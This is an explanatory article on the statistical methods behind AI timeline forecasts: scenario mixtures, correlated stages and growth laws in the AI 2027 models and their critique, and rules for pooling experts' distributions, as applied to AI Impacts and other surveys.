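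Multiplication is correct for two independent measurements of one quantity, and a conflict between them would suggest that one is faulty. Cotra's hypotheses, however, are rival claims about what training resembles. If it resembles a human lifetime, the evolution anchor is irrelevant, and a value between the two anchors is not especially likely. The commenter is therefore right, and the mixture is the better method here. For the same reason, branches have to be alternatives, so two estimates that might both be informative about the same scenario don't belong in separate branches.

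#### What the weights could not cover

Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux", and her estimates varied widely with her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2 percent at its most conservative, 18 percent as a best guess and 45 percent at its most aggressive.

Astral Codex Ten's later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits the report with predicting the current AI boom but says its headline date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". The weights may not have been the main problem. According to the AI Futures Project, a later model by Tom Davidson used the report's method for estimating the training requirement and originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. With the newer data,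 the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Cotra's anchors shared much of their projection of prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Spreading the weight over thirteen orders of magnitude protected the forecast against a wrong anchor, but not against a mistake in the shared parts of the projection. A forecaster who doubts a shared trend can also split it into branches, for instance by assigning a 30 percent chance to spending growing twice as fast. These branches describe how a quantity grows rather than how long the wait will be, so the forecaster has to simulate each one to get its dates before applying the weights.

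## Adding stages and simulating growth

Many milestones require several steps to happen in sequence, so forecasters have to add the durations of those steps. The benchmarks-and-gaps model behind *AI 2027* adds the time it takes to close each gap between RE-Bench saturation and a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic end each gap with a milestone that is strictly harder than the one before, so no gap can close before the previous one does.

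One of the gaps, reaching a long enough time horizon, has its own simulation. The other six have lognormal distributions. These are Lifland's estimates from April 2025, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with means calculated from his intervals.

| Gap | 80 percent interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex codebases | 0.5 to 18 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| No external feedback | 0.8 to 45 | 6.0 | 20.7 |
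| Several interacting projects | 0.5 to 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Specialized skills | 0.5 to 6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Cost and speed | 1 to 48 | 6.9 | 21.7 |
| Unforeseen gaps | 1 to 30 | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| Sum of the column | 4.3 to 151 | 25 | 68 |

### Why percentiles do not add

The sum in the last column is always right because the mean of a total is the sum of the means, however the stages are related. The six gaps therefore take 68 months on average. The sums in the other columns are percentiles of the total only if all six gaps rise and fall together, so that a run with one gap at its 10th percentile has every gap at its 10th percentile.

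If the gaps are independent, the chance that all six are at or below their 10th percentiles is one in a million, and a total of 4.3 months or less is far less likely than one in ten. The median total is also longer than 25 months, the sum of the medians, because a gap with a median of 6 months can be at most 6 months shorter than that but can easily be 20 or 40 months longer. With six independent gaps, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one lands in its slowest tenth, so only about a fifth of runs finish within 25 months.

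Here is the total under three assumptions. The figures in the top two rows are approximate.

| Relation between the gaps | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of less than 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17 months | 44 months | 130 months | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 6.5 months | 30 months | 150 months | 22% |
| All move together | 4.3 months | 25 months | 151 months | 30% |

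Correlation between the gaps greatly affects the lower end of the total, because the total is short only if every gap is short. It hardly affects the upper end, since one very slow gap is enough to make the total long. A forecaster who wants to know how soon a milestone might arrive therefore has to account for correlation, even if each gap's interval is perfect.

Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7, because they thought the difficulties of reaching the different capabilities were likely to be related. Their program draws six standard normal values with that correlation, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the percentile in the lognormal for its gap. An equivalent method is to give each gap the value

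Zᵢ = √0.7 · M + √0.3 · εᵢ,

where M is a shared normal variable and εᵢ is separate for each gap. M stands for whatever makes all the gaps easy or hard at once. When M is one standard deviation below its mean, the six gaps typically take 10 months together. When M is at its mean they take 30, and when it is one standard deviation above they take 98.

A positive correlation is reasonable. If AI skills generalize well, an AI that can handle huge codebases has probably also learned to work without constant feedback. The same person also made all six estimates and may be too optimistic about all of them. But nothing in the forecast supports choosing 0.7 rather than 0.4. The choice was in a footnote, even though a correlation of 0.7 makes closing all six gaps within a year about seven times as likely as it would be with independent draws.

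### One run of the simulation

A run of the benchmarks-and-gaps model goes through these steps.

1. The program draws a date for the saturation of RE-Bench.
2. It draws the time horizon that AIs will have at that point (0.5 to 15 hours for Lifland), the horizon they need (8 to 1,000 hours) and a doubling time. It also picks a rule for how the doubling time changes. Together these give the size of the time-horizon gap, for which Lifland's simulated median is 18 months, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 144.
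3. It draws the six other gaps with their correlation and adds everything up.
4. It moves through this total day by day. AI speeds up research a little at the start and a lot by the end, so a calendar day covers more and more than a day of progress at the 2024 pace.
5. It subtracts 0.25 to 6 months, because the company will have the system internally before the public does.

Thousands of runs give thousands of arrival dates, and the median and the 80 percent interval can be read off after sorting them.

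The fourth step also includes a slowdown. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the growth of computing power would halve from 2029 because companies could no longer raise their spending on it as quickly. They also expected the number of human researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028. For research that humans and AIs do together, they calculate the slower rate of progress in two ways and take the geometric mean. The first method halves the whole rate, and the second subtracts 0.5, as if the AIs' contribution were unaffected. A rate of 3 would become 1.5 by the first method and 2.5 by the second, so the program uses 1.94.

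Some inputs depend on one another in ways that a correlation between the six gaps doesn't capture. Lifland's estimate of 3 months for the complex codebase gap assumes that the time horizon doubles about every 3 months by then. In a run where the doubling time is 12 months, the gap should probably be longer, but the program draws the two independently. A better simulation would calculate the gap from the doubling time in each run.

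### Three growth laws

The time-horizon-extension model is simpler. It starts from the best public AI's time horizon in March 2025, which was 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate, and extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It doesn't model the gaps separately, so Lifland allowed for them by raising the required horizon. He thought an AI able to do 6-month tasks in real work would be enough, but METR's test tasks are tidier than real work, and the people who set the human times on them were not the very best engineers. He therefore required 10 work-years on an extension of METR's tasks. He gave more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps model because it treats the gaps explicitly.

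From 15 minutes to 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours, is a factor of 80,000, which takes

n = log₂ 80,000 = 16.3 doublings.

How long that takes depends on whether the doubling time stays constant. Lifland assigned 45 percent probability to a constant doubling time (exponential growth), 45 percent to each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before (superexponential), and 10 percent to each taking 10 percent more (subexponential). Jurkovic's weights were 50, 40 and 10. These form a mixture whose branches are growth laws instead of distributions of times.

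If the initial doubling time is D, exponential growth takes nD. If each doubling takes r times as long as its predecessor, the times form a geometric series, and the total is

T = D(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

The results below are in months, based on a doubling time of 4.5 months and before any adjustment for cost, speed or AI's help with research.

| Required time horizon | Superexponential (r = 0.9) | Exponential | Subexponential (r = 1.1) |
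|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| 10 years | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 41 | 104 | 365 |

These three requirements are the lower bound, median and upper bound of Lifland's estimate. Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years adds 31 months under exponential growth and more than 16 years under subexponential growth, but only 4 months under superexponential growth. In the superexponential branch, rⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so T approaches D/(1 − r), which is 45 months, and the formula gives an infinite time horizon at that point. The arrival date in this branch therefore depends almost entirely on D and r, and very little on how capable a superhuman coder has to be.

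In April 2025, r was a fixed number. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the one before, instead of 10 percent less, the superexponential branch would need 51 months instead of 37, and if each took 15 percent less, it would need 28. Varying r over this range changes the result by 23 months, while varying the requirement from one month to 1,200 years changes it by 13. Leaving out the uncertainty in r therefore made the branch's result look much more certain than it was.

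### Where the median falls

If the doubling time and the requirement are known exactly, the mixture has 45 percent of its probability at 37 months, 45 percent at 73 and 10 percent at 168. The cumulative probability reaches 45 percent at 37 months and stays there until 73, so the median is 73 months. If the superexponential weight rose from 45 to 51 percent, a change most people would consider trivial, the median would drop to 37 months, three years earlier.

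The real branches each cover a range of arrival dates. If those ranges did not overlap, the superexponential runs would all arrive first and contribute 45 percent of the total probability. Reaching the overall median would take another 5 percentage points from the exponential branch, which holds 45, so the median would fall at that branch's 11th percentile, an unusually fast case of exponential growth.

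With Lifland's intervals for the doubling time and the requirement, the branches overlap. The medians are about 37 months for the superexponential branch, 74 for the exponential one and 55 for the mixture. By month 55, about 78 percent of superexponential runs have arrived, but only 32 percent of exponential ones. Moving 10 points of weight from exponential to superexponential growth brings the mixture's median forward by only about 4 months, to 51. Moving all of the superexponential weight to exponential growth would delay it to about 78 months. The median is therefore very sensitive to the weights when each branch gives a precise date, and much less so when the uncertainty within the branches is wide enough to make them overlap.

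The published results follow the same pattern. According to the AI Futures Project, the original time-horizon model with every input at its median predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. Lifland's overall median was between the two, in August 2027.

### Speedups and the interpolation bug

These dates are much earlier than 37 or 73 months from March 2025 because, in the model, AI speeds up the research. In Lifland's forecast, AI made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Half of AI progress in the model comes from algorithms and half from computing power, which AI does not speed up. If AI makes algorithmic progress m times as fast, overall progress is therefore (1 + m)/2 times as fast.

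The program has to find m for every point in between. The published code used

m = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x,

where x is the share of the work already done. Halfway through, this gives 3.06. Lifland had intended to interpolate the part of the multiplier above 1:

m = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^x.

This gives 1.87 halfway through. He reasoned that going from a 10 percent speedup to a 20 percent one is about as hard as going from 100 percent to 200. The code had left out subtracting 1 before interpolating and adding it back afterwards.

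Adding up the time each small piece of work takes, which is its size divided by the current rate, gives the effect on the forecast. The calendar time is 52 percent of the work measured in 2024-months with the published formula and 65 percent with the intended one. These percentages are the same for any amount of work, because the speedup depends only on the fraction completed.

For superexponential growth, the 37 months plus about 4 to reach the required cost and speed become 21 calendar months with the bug and 27 without it. For exponential growth, 77 months become 40 with the bug and 50 without it. Subtracting a month for the internal lead gives December 2026 and July 2028 with the bug, within about two months of the dates that the AI Futures Project gives for its model. The bug therefore moved the date forward by about 5 months for superexponential growth and 10 months for exponential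 growth. In the group's own simulation, fixing the bug alone would have delayed the median by 9 months.

titotal found the problem by running the formula backwards. A share of work below zero stands for the past, and for 2022 the published formula gives a multiplier of about 0.6. This would mean that AI tools were slowing research down to 60 percent of its normal speed, and it contradicts Jurkovic's own estimate that AI sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent in 2022–2024. The intended formula cannot fall below 1, however far back it goes. A forecaster can check any model of growth like this in a few minutes, and it is one of the few checks available before the forecast dates arrive.

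### The changes of May 2025

Lifland had revised both models by then. He published how many months each change moved the median date for the superhuman coder.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| A growing chance of superexponential growth at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress that comes from software | +3 | +2 |
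| Raising that share from 50 to 55 percent | −1 | −3 |
| New projections of the number of researchers | 0 | +4 |
| New projections of computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about r | +1 | +1 |

In total, the median moved by 18 months in the time-horizon model, to February 2029, and by 15 months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The individual effects in the columns add up to 21 and 13 months. Lifland and Jurkovic explain that each effect comes from only 5,000 runs, which leaves an error of a month or two. The effects also need not add up to the total, because a change that lengthens the work has less impact once another change has altered the speed of research.

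In the original version, an AI that doubled the speed of research would double the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as it was in use. The largest change in the revision is the assumption that each doubling of the total research effort so far yields the same amount of progress. Researchers who work twice as fast then make faster progress at first, but they also use up the easier discoveries sooner.

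The new rule for superexponential growth gives a 25 percent chance that doublings get faster from the start and a 10 percent chance that they get slower. In most of the remaining runs, growth is exponential until the horizon reaches a random length, then superexponential. If the change came at a horizon of one month, for example, reaching the 10-year requirement would take 65 months, compared with 37 for superexponential growth from the start and 73 for exponential growth throughout. Runs that switch partway can give times between those of the two branches, so the median depends less on a single weight.

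titotal found the delayed start hard to justify. Part of the original case for superexponential growth was that METR's trend had recently accelerated, and a run that stays exponential for years cannot rely on that. Lifland's answer was that the conceptual argument is stronger at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from 1-day tasks to 10-day tasks. That is a coherent reason for a delay, but it gives no particular horizon at which growth should change.

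### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal, a computational physicist, published the critique in June 2025. The group paid $500 for the errors it contained and answered at length in December, in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Most of the argument concerns the growth laws.

#### An infinite horizon

titotal objected that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after D/(1 − r) months whatever the starting point. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the work requires 36 more doublings. Exponential growth would need 161 more months for these, but the superexponential formula adds only 8.

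The group replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the initial doubling time. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a less capable AI must have a longer doubling time, so the whole curve should shift to the right. Halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes should add a first doubling of 5 months, whereas changing only the starting horizon delays the arrival by less than one month.

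This is logically correct, so titotal's test does not show an error in the forecast for 2025. But on the shifted curve, starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take 16 years and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160. The formula is hard to defend over such a range, and the group says it doesn't believe the formula is exactly right. D, r and the starting horizon depend on each other, so a user who changes one in the published code without adjusting the others gets a misleading answer about how sensitive the forecast is.

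#### Whether growth is superexponential at all

titotal thought that a weight of 40 or 45 percent on this curve had very little support. One of the original arguments was that the delay between finishing a model and releasing it had been shrinking. titotal showed that this points the other way, because shorter delays make public progress look faster than the underlying progress was. The group withdrew the argument.

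It nevertheless concluded that the weight should have been higher than 45 percent. Its main reason is that an AI that is better than humans at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, since the horizon measures how long a task takes people. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI can be built with finite computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

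In April the forecasters had been less sure of this themselves. They had noted that METR grades an AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person, so an AI whose success rate keeps falling on longer tasks has a finite horizon even if it outperforms every human. The reply describes three ways a superhuman AI's success rate could depend on task length. It could rise, because longer tasks allow more time and computing power. It could fall but level off above 80 percent. Or it could fall below 80 percent at some enormous length. The 80 percent horizon is infinite in the first two cases, which the group considers substantially more likely.

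The other reason is that long tasks depend on planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, while very short tasks depend more on specialized knowledge. Planning skills carry over from one long task to another, so an AI that can handle a 1,000-year task should not need much more skill to handle a 2,000-year one.

Even if both arguments are right, they imply little about the next few years. The group concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though it doesn't expect this. Lifland also tried to estimate r from his own sense of difficulty, without looking at what his answers implied. He got an r of about 0.93 by comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years. A formula with a constant r cannot match both, and by his estimates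 it is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other functions but found none that fit better and were about as simple.

The data don't settle the question either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points, and both matched closely. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite time horizon and the other reaches a few months. The group agreed with this part of the critique. Both sides also agree that METR's recent acceleration is weak evidence for superexponential growth. Peter Johnson had added that the forecast counted the acceleration twice, because the model already assumes that AI is speeding up research, which could explain a faster trend without any change in r.

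#### The other criticisms

titotal pointed out that even the "exponential" branch is superexponential in calendar time, because of the speedup from AI. The group now states that the growth laws apply before that speedup. The distinction matters to anybody who wants to set the weights. A person who expects the horizon to double at a steady rate in calendar time, including AI's help, does not believe in the model's exponential branch.

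The benchmarks-and-gaps model has a similar problem. It uses a median doubling time of 3 months after RE-Bench saturation, partly because growth might be superexponential until then. But every run draws its doubling time from the same interval, so even runs that assume exponential growth include the effect of superexponential growth. The doubling time, like any other estimate inside a branch, should have been conditional on the growth law. The group accepted that it had combined the parts of this model badly, especially RE-Bench and the time horizon.

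titotal also extended the growth curves back to GPT-2 and found that the superexponential one fitted METR's history poorly. Much of this came from the interpolation bug, which made past research far too slow. With the fix, the superexponential curve fits the past well, while the exponential curve gets worse at the three earliest points, where its faster doubling time doesn't match the older trend. The group admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since it had not run this check before publishing. It gives such fits limited weight because the history is short and noisy, and combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

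Another complaint was that the group had widely shared a graph as an illustration of its forecast, though no version of the model had produced it. Lifland had meant to draw a simple curve in which each doubling takes 15 percent less time, but a coding error applied the 15 percent to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. The group apologized for the error and the labeling. It said that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path, so plotting the model would have made new results look like stronger evidence for short timelines. This may be true, but readers who compared new AIs with the curve had no way of knowing it.

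The remaining disagreement is about whether to publish such a model at all. titotal argued that a model with so many guessed parameters and so few data points needs strong conceptual or empirical support before anyone bases life decisions on it, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The group answered that people have to act on some view of AI timelines, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". If the group left a factor such as AI's help with research out of the model, it would have to adjust for it by intuition, and nobody could inspect the adjustment.

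The model's history partly supports both positions. Critics could find the bug only because the forecast had published code, an advantage over a bare opinion. But fixing all the problems titotal and Johnson had raised, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent. The original 80 percent interval easily contained the new median, but it did not indicate that the model itself would change this much within eight months.

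### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both models with a single one that simulates how an AI company's computing power, researchers and software change over time. Milestones such as the automated coder arrive when the company's AIs become capable enough. The new model has no RE-Bench stage or list of gaps.

The time horizon is still central, but it now depends on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If the first doubling of the horizon requires an increase of τ orders of magnitude in effective compute, the next requires dτ, then d²τ, which is the same geometric series as before but with compute in place of months. The parameter d replaces the three branches, since growth is superexponential if d is below 1, exponential if d is exactly 1 and subexponential if d is above 1.

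The group's median for d is 0.92. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years then takes 9.3τ, compared with 8.2τ for the old value of 0.9 and 16.3τ for exponential growth. To produce calendar dates, the model needs the growth rate of effective compute, which it calculates from the company's hardware, its human researchers, the computing power available for experiments and the contribution of its AIs.

The model draws its inputs at random in each run, as the earlier models did. Some inputs are based on data, but the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. By early December 2025, the group had raised its median estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6 months.

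With median inputs, the new model gives a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 of the old time-horizon model under superexponential growth. The group attributes the difference to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth of computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments limited by computing power | 1 year |
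| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |

AIs' 80 percent time horizons grew more slowly than the old model predicted with its median inputs, which accounts for 0.6 of the last year. New assumptions about how research works and how fast its inputs will grow account for most of the rest of the five years.

The forecast still depends heavily on the growth law. Kokotajlo reports that with his inputs, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth delays the automated coder by 5 years, to 2034. If he also uses the doubling time of about 4 months seen since 2024, the date is 2030. He was not sure his other inputs should stay the same in this test, because he would interpret time horizons differently if their growth were exponential.

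The new model also treats the correlation between stages differently. The old forecasts used separate models for the arrival of the superhuman coder and the later steps to superintelligence. In the new model, every run goes through all the stages with one set of inputs, and the group correlated the inputs for how fast coding improves with those for how fast research judgment improves. Some inputs also increase AI's effect on research both before and after coding is automated.

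In the new model, short timelines tend to come with fast progress afterwards. One measure of this is how long each doubling of AI's research speedup takes compared with the previous one, once AI does all the research and only its research judgment keeps improving. In the old takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, 17 percent of all runs are at least that fast, compared with 35 percent of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. A forecaster who drew the arrival date and the later steps from separate distributions would miss this link and underestimate how often superintelligence quickly follows an early superhuman coder.

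Kokotajlo doubts that the correlation has the right sign. If the automated coder takes decades, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. The first methods to achieve it will probably also use that power inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for quick improvements. Late arrival could then lead to a faster takeoff than early arrival, and the total time to superintelligence would have a narrower distribution than the model gives.

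## Pooling several forecasters and models

Forecasters who run the same simulation with different inputs get different distributions, and a survey produces hundreds of them. Pooling combines several distributions for the same milestone into a single timeline. The forecasts should use the same definition of the milestone and the same assumptions, because otherwise the pooled distribution will reflect differences in these as well as disagreement about AI.

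### Four rules

Let Fᵢ(t) be forecaster i's cumulative probability at time t, Qᵢ(p) the time when that probability reaches p, and wᵢ the forecaster's weight, where the weights add up to 1.

Averaging probabilities means averaging the heights of the curves at each date:

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t).

A linear pool is a weighted average of the forecasters' probability distributions. It has the same formula as a mixture of scenarios and makes the same assumption, that one forecaster has the right distribution and each forecaster's weight is the probability that it is theirs. Disagreement among the forecasters therefore makes the pooled distribution wider.

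Averaging dates means averaging the curves sideways, at each probability:

Q(p) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(p), or, for a geometric average, ln Q(p) = Σ wᵢ ln Qᵢ(p).

This rule treats the forecasts as inaccurate versions of one underlying distribution, with errors that partly cancel. The pooled distribution is about as wide as a typical forecaster's, however far apart the forecasts are.

The median takes the middle probability at each date:

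F(t) = median of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t).

It makes sense if extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than insights.

The geometric mean of odds works with F/(1 − F) instead of F:

F(t)/(1 − F(t)) = Π [Fᵢ(t)/(1 − Fᵢ(t))]^wᵢ.

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme probabilities more influence than the ordinary average does. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts, 1 and 10 percent, and 0.1 and 10 percent. The ordinary averages are 5.5 and 5.05 percent, so a tenfold difference in one forecast hardly changes the result. With the geometric mean of odds, the results are 3.2 and 1.0 percent.

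### Two forecasters who disagree

Suppose one forecaster gives an 80 percent interval of 2 to 8 years and another gives 10 to 40. Both distributions are lognormal with a σ of 0.54, and their medians are 4 and 20 years. With equal weights, the rules give these results:

| Rule | 80 percent interval | Median | Chance by year 4 | Chance between years 8 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 2.5 to 31.5 years | 8.9 years | 25% | 5.5% |
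| Arithmetic average of dates | 6 to 24 years | 12 years | 2% | 14% |
| Geometric average of dates | 4.5 to 18 years | 8.9 years | 7% | 16% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.1 to 15.6 years | 8.9 years | 4% | 21% |

Three of the four medians agree, but the chance of arrival by year 4 varies by a factor of twelve. The faster forecaster gives a 50 percent chance and the slower one 0.15 percent. Averaging these probabilities gives about 25 percent, half the faster forecaster's figure. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives only 4 percent, because the slower forecaster's odds of about 1 to 680 count as strong evidence against an early arrival.

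The last column shows the drawback of a narrow result. Each forecaster gives years 8 to 10 a probability of 5.5 percent, but averaging their dates or odds makes that period three or four times as likely. The middle is the best guess if the two share a theory and differ only in how they read noisy data, but if they disagree because one expects current methods to suffice and the other doesn't, there is no reason to expect an arrival in between.

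The table leaves out the median because the median of two forecasts is the same as their average. If a third forecaster gives an interval of 3 to 12 years, the three curves never cross, so the median is the third forecaster's distribution. It would stay the same if the slowest forecaster said 100 to 400 years instead of 10 to 40.

With an odd number of forecasters, the median of the probabilities and the median of the dates are the same curve. The median probability at time t is at least p exactly when more than half of the forecasters assign at least p by then, which is also when the median date for p is no later than t. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that it holds under certain conditions. The two curves can differ when the number of forecasters is even, because the usual median then averages the two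 middle values. For two forecasters, the top row of the table shows the median of the probabilities and the row below it shows the median of the dates. The difference is negligible in a survey of a thousand people.

### What statisticians have found

Most applications still focus on the linear pool, according to a 2019 paper cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). But if every forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they call 10 percent likely happen 10 percent of the time, the linear pool is not calibrated and its intervals are too wide. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) credits this result to Hora and to Gneiting and Ranjan.

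The linear pool can be too wide because it can count the same error twice. Suppose two forecasters each estimate a date with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 5 years, and each reports a normal distribution of that width. Their errors partly cancel, so the error in the midpoint of their estimates has a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. The linear pool instead widens the reported distributions to cover the gap between the estimates, which gives a typical standard deviation of 6.1 years. Averaging the two forecasters' dates at each percentile gives 5 years, which is closer but still too wide.

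If both forecasters are overconfident and report standard deviations of 2.5 years, but their errors are as large as before, the linear pool has a standard deviation of 4.3 years, fairly close to the correct 3.5. Averaging the dates gives 2.5, which is still too narrow. The better rule therefore depends on how well calibrated the individual intervals are and how much of their error the forecasters share.

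In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler prove that averaging quantiles, such as the dates forecasters give for the same probability, produces a distribution with the same mean as the linear pool and a lower variance. When they compared the two methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, averaging quantiles did better both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident. A 2017 comparison by Busetti, reviewed in *Forecast combinations* (2022), also favored averaging quantiles over the linear pool when individual forecasts had large biases.

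Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, reached a much less favorable conclusion from 49 studies in which experts gave intervals for uncertain quantities. The averaged quantiles were the most informative of the combinations he tested, but in 28 of the studies, a test at the 5 percent level would reject the hypothesis that they were statistically accurate. When Cooke weighted the experts by their performance instead, the test would reject that hypothesis in only 3 studies.

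AI timeline forecasts resemble the expert judgments in Cooke's studies more than they resemble quarterly economic forecasts. Economists who forecast inflation learn the outcome within a year or two and can correct their habits, but nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of superhuman AI. We should therefore expect timeline forecasters to be overconfident. This is a reason to prefer the linear pool, because its extra width offsets some of that overconfidence.

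Some newer rules aim for a width in between. *Angular Combining* averages the curves along a slanted line, between the vertical direction of the linear pool and the horizontal direction of averaged dates. Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends a method that passes the linear pool through a second curve:

F(t) = B(Σ wᵢFᵢ(t)),

where B is the cumulative probability of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both are 1, B changes nothing. If both are 2, B(x) is 3x² − 2x³, which pushes probabilities away from 50 percent. In the example, the chance by year 4 then falls from 25 to 16 percent and the interval narrows to 3.4 to 23 years.

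*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses this method for waiting times and notes that α, β and the weights have to be estimated from training data. Weather forecasters have plenty of past forecasts and outcomes to use, but someone forecasting AI timelines would have to guess α and β, and that guess would determine how confident the pooled forecast looks.

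### What the rules did to the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts pooled the answers to its 2023 survey by averaging the participants' probabilities. Adamczewski tried the alternative pooling methods on the same answers and found that most of them don't work.

Averaging the dates fails because a date can be very late but not earlier than now, so a few very late answers can dominate the mean. In the raw answers, the median participant gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do all occupations within 70 years, while the mean answer was 784,000 years. AI Impacts counts "never" as 100 million years, so less than 1 percent of participants answering "never" could produce that mean.

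The geometric mean of odds fails when any forecast is exactly 0 or 1. Because the odds are multiplied together, a single probability of 0 makes the pooled probability 0, whatever the other participants answered. A single probability of 1 makes the pooled probability 1, and if both occur the result is undefined. At nearly every date, some of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Rounding makes this worse, because a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1. More precise arithmetic would not solve the problem, since many participants typed 0 or 100 percent themselves.

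The standard fix is to winsorize the answers, replacing any beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Adamczewski rejects this for a headline result because the limit is subjective and has an enormous effect. He found that the average of probabilities roughly matches the geometric mean of odds if he raises answers below about 10 percent to 10 percent and lowers those above about 90 percent to 90 percent. He considers this extreme distrust of the answers, especially in a survey that asks half of its participants for their 10 and 90 percent dates.

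That left the average and the median of the probabilities. On all six milestones he plotted, the median curve starts below the average curve and ends above it. Early on, most participants give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull up the average. Later, most are nearly certain and a few doubters pull it down. The table compares his preferred curve with the results of the original method.

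| Question and rule | 20 percent date | 50 percent date | 80 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The median curve reaches 80 percent before the average for tasks alone, even though it includes the much later answers about occupations. He also changed the curve fitting, but that had little effect, so the median rule must account for most of the difference.

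The median's narrower result isn't necessarily better. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near 0 and 100 percent. If 51 of 100 people say 0 and 49 say 100, the median is 0, but it becomes 100 if two people switch from 0 to 100. The average moves only from 49 to 51 percent, which describes a divided group far better. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it only because it gives the same answer whether he pools probabilities or dates.

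The fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the current 50 percent date for all tasks as 2042. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts had planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, and that code offers both rules, so anyone comparing two rounds should first check that they used the same rule.

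### Two smaller groups

The choice between mean and median mattered even more in an older survey. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) asked four groups of experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the about 550 people they asked, 170 responded.

| Chance that it exists | Median year | Mean year | Answered "never" |
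|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

Participants could choose any year up to 5000, so outliers could only be late. The median is a better summary than the mean here, because changing one person's answer from 2040 to 3000 raises the mean of the 163 answers by six years but hardly moves the median.

Both columns leave out the people who answered "never". Including them would make the mean infinite and the medians later, though only slightly for the 50 percent date. For the 90 percent date, if the other 142 people all named a year, the true median would be the year by which 60 percent of their answers fall, rather than 50 percent as in the table.

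The overall median of 2040 also depends on who responded. It equals the median for participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65 percent of whom responded. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, while a Greek professional association with about 250 members supplied 26. Counting every response equally gives more weight to groups with higher response rates. Averaging the four group medians instead would give 2047.

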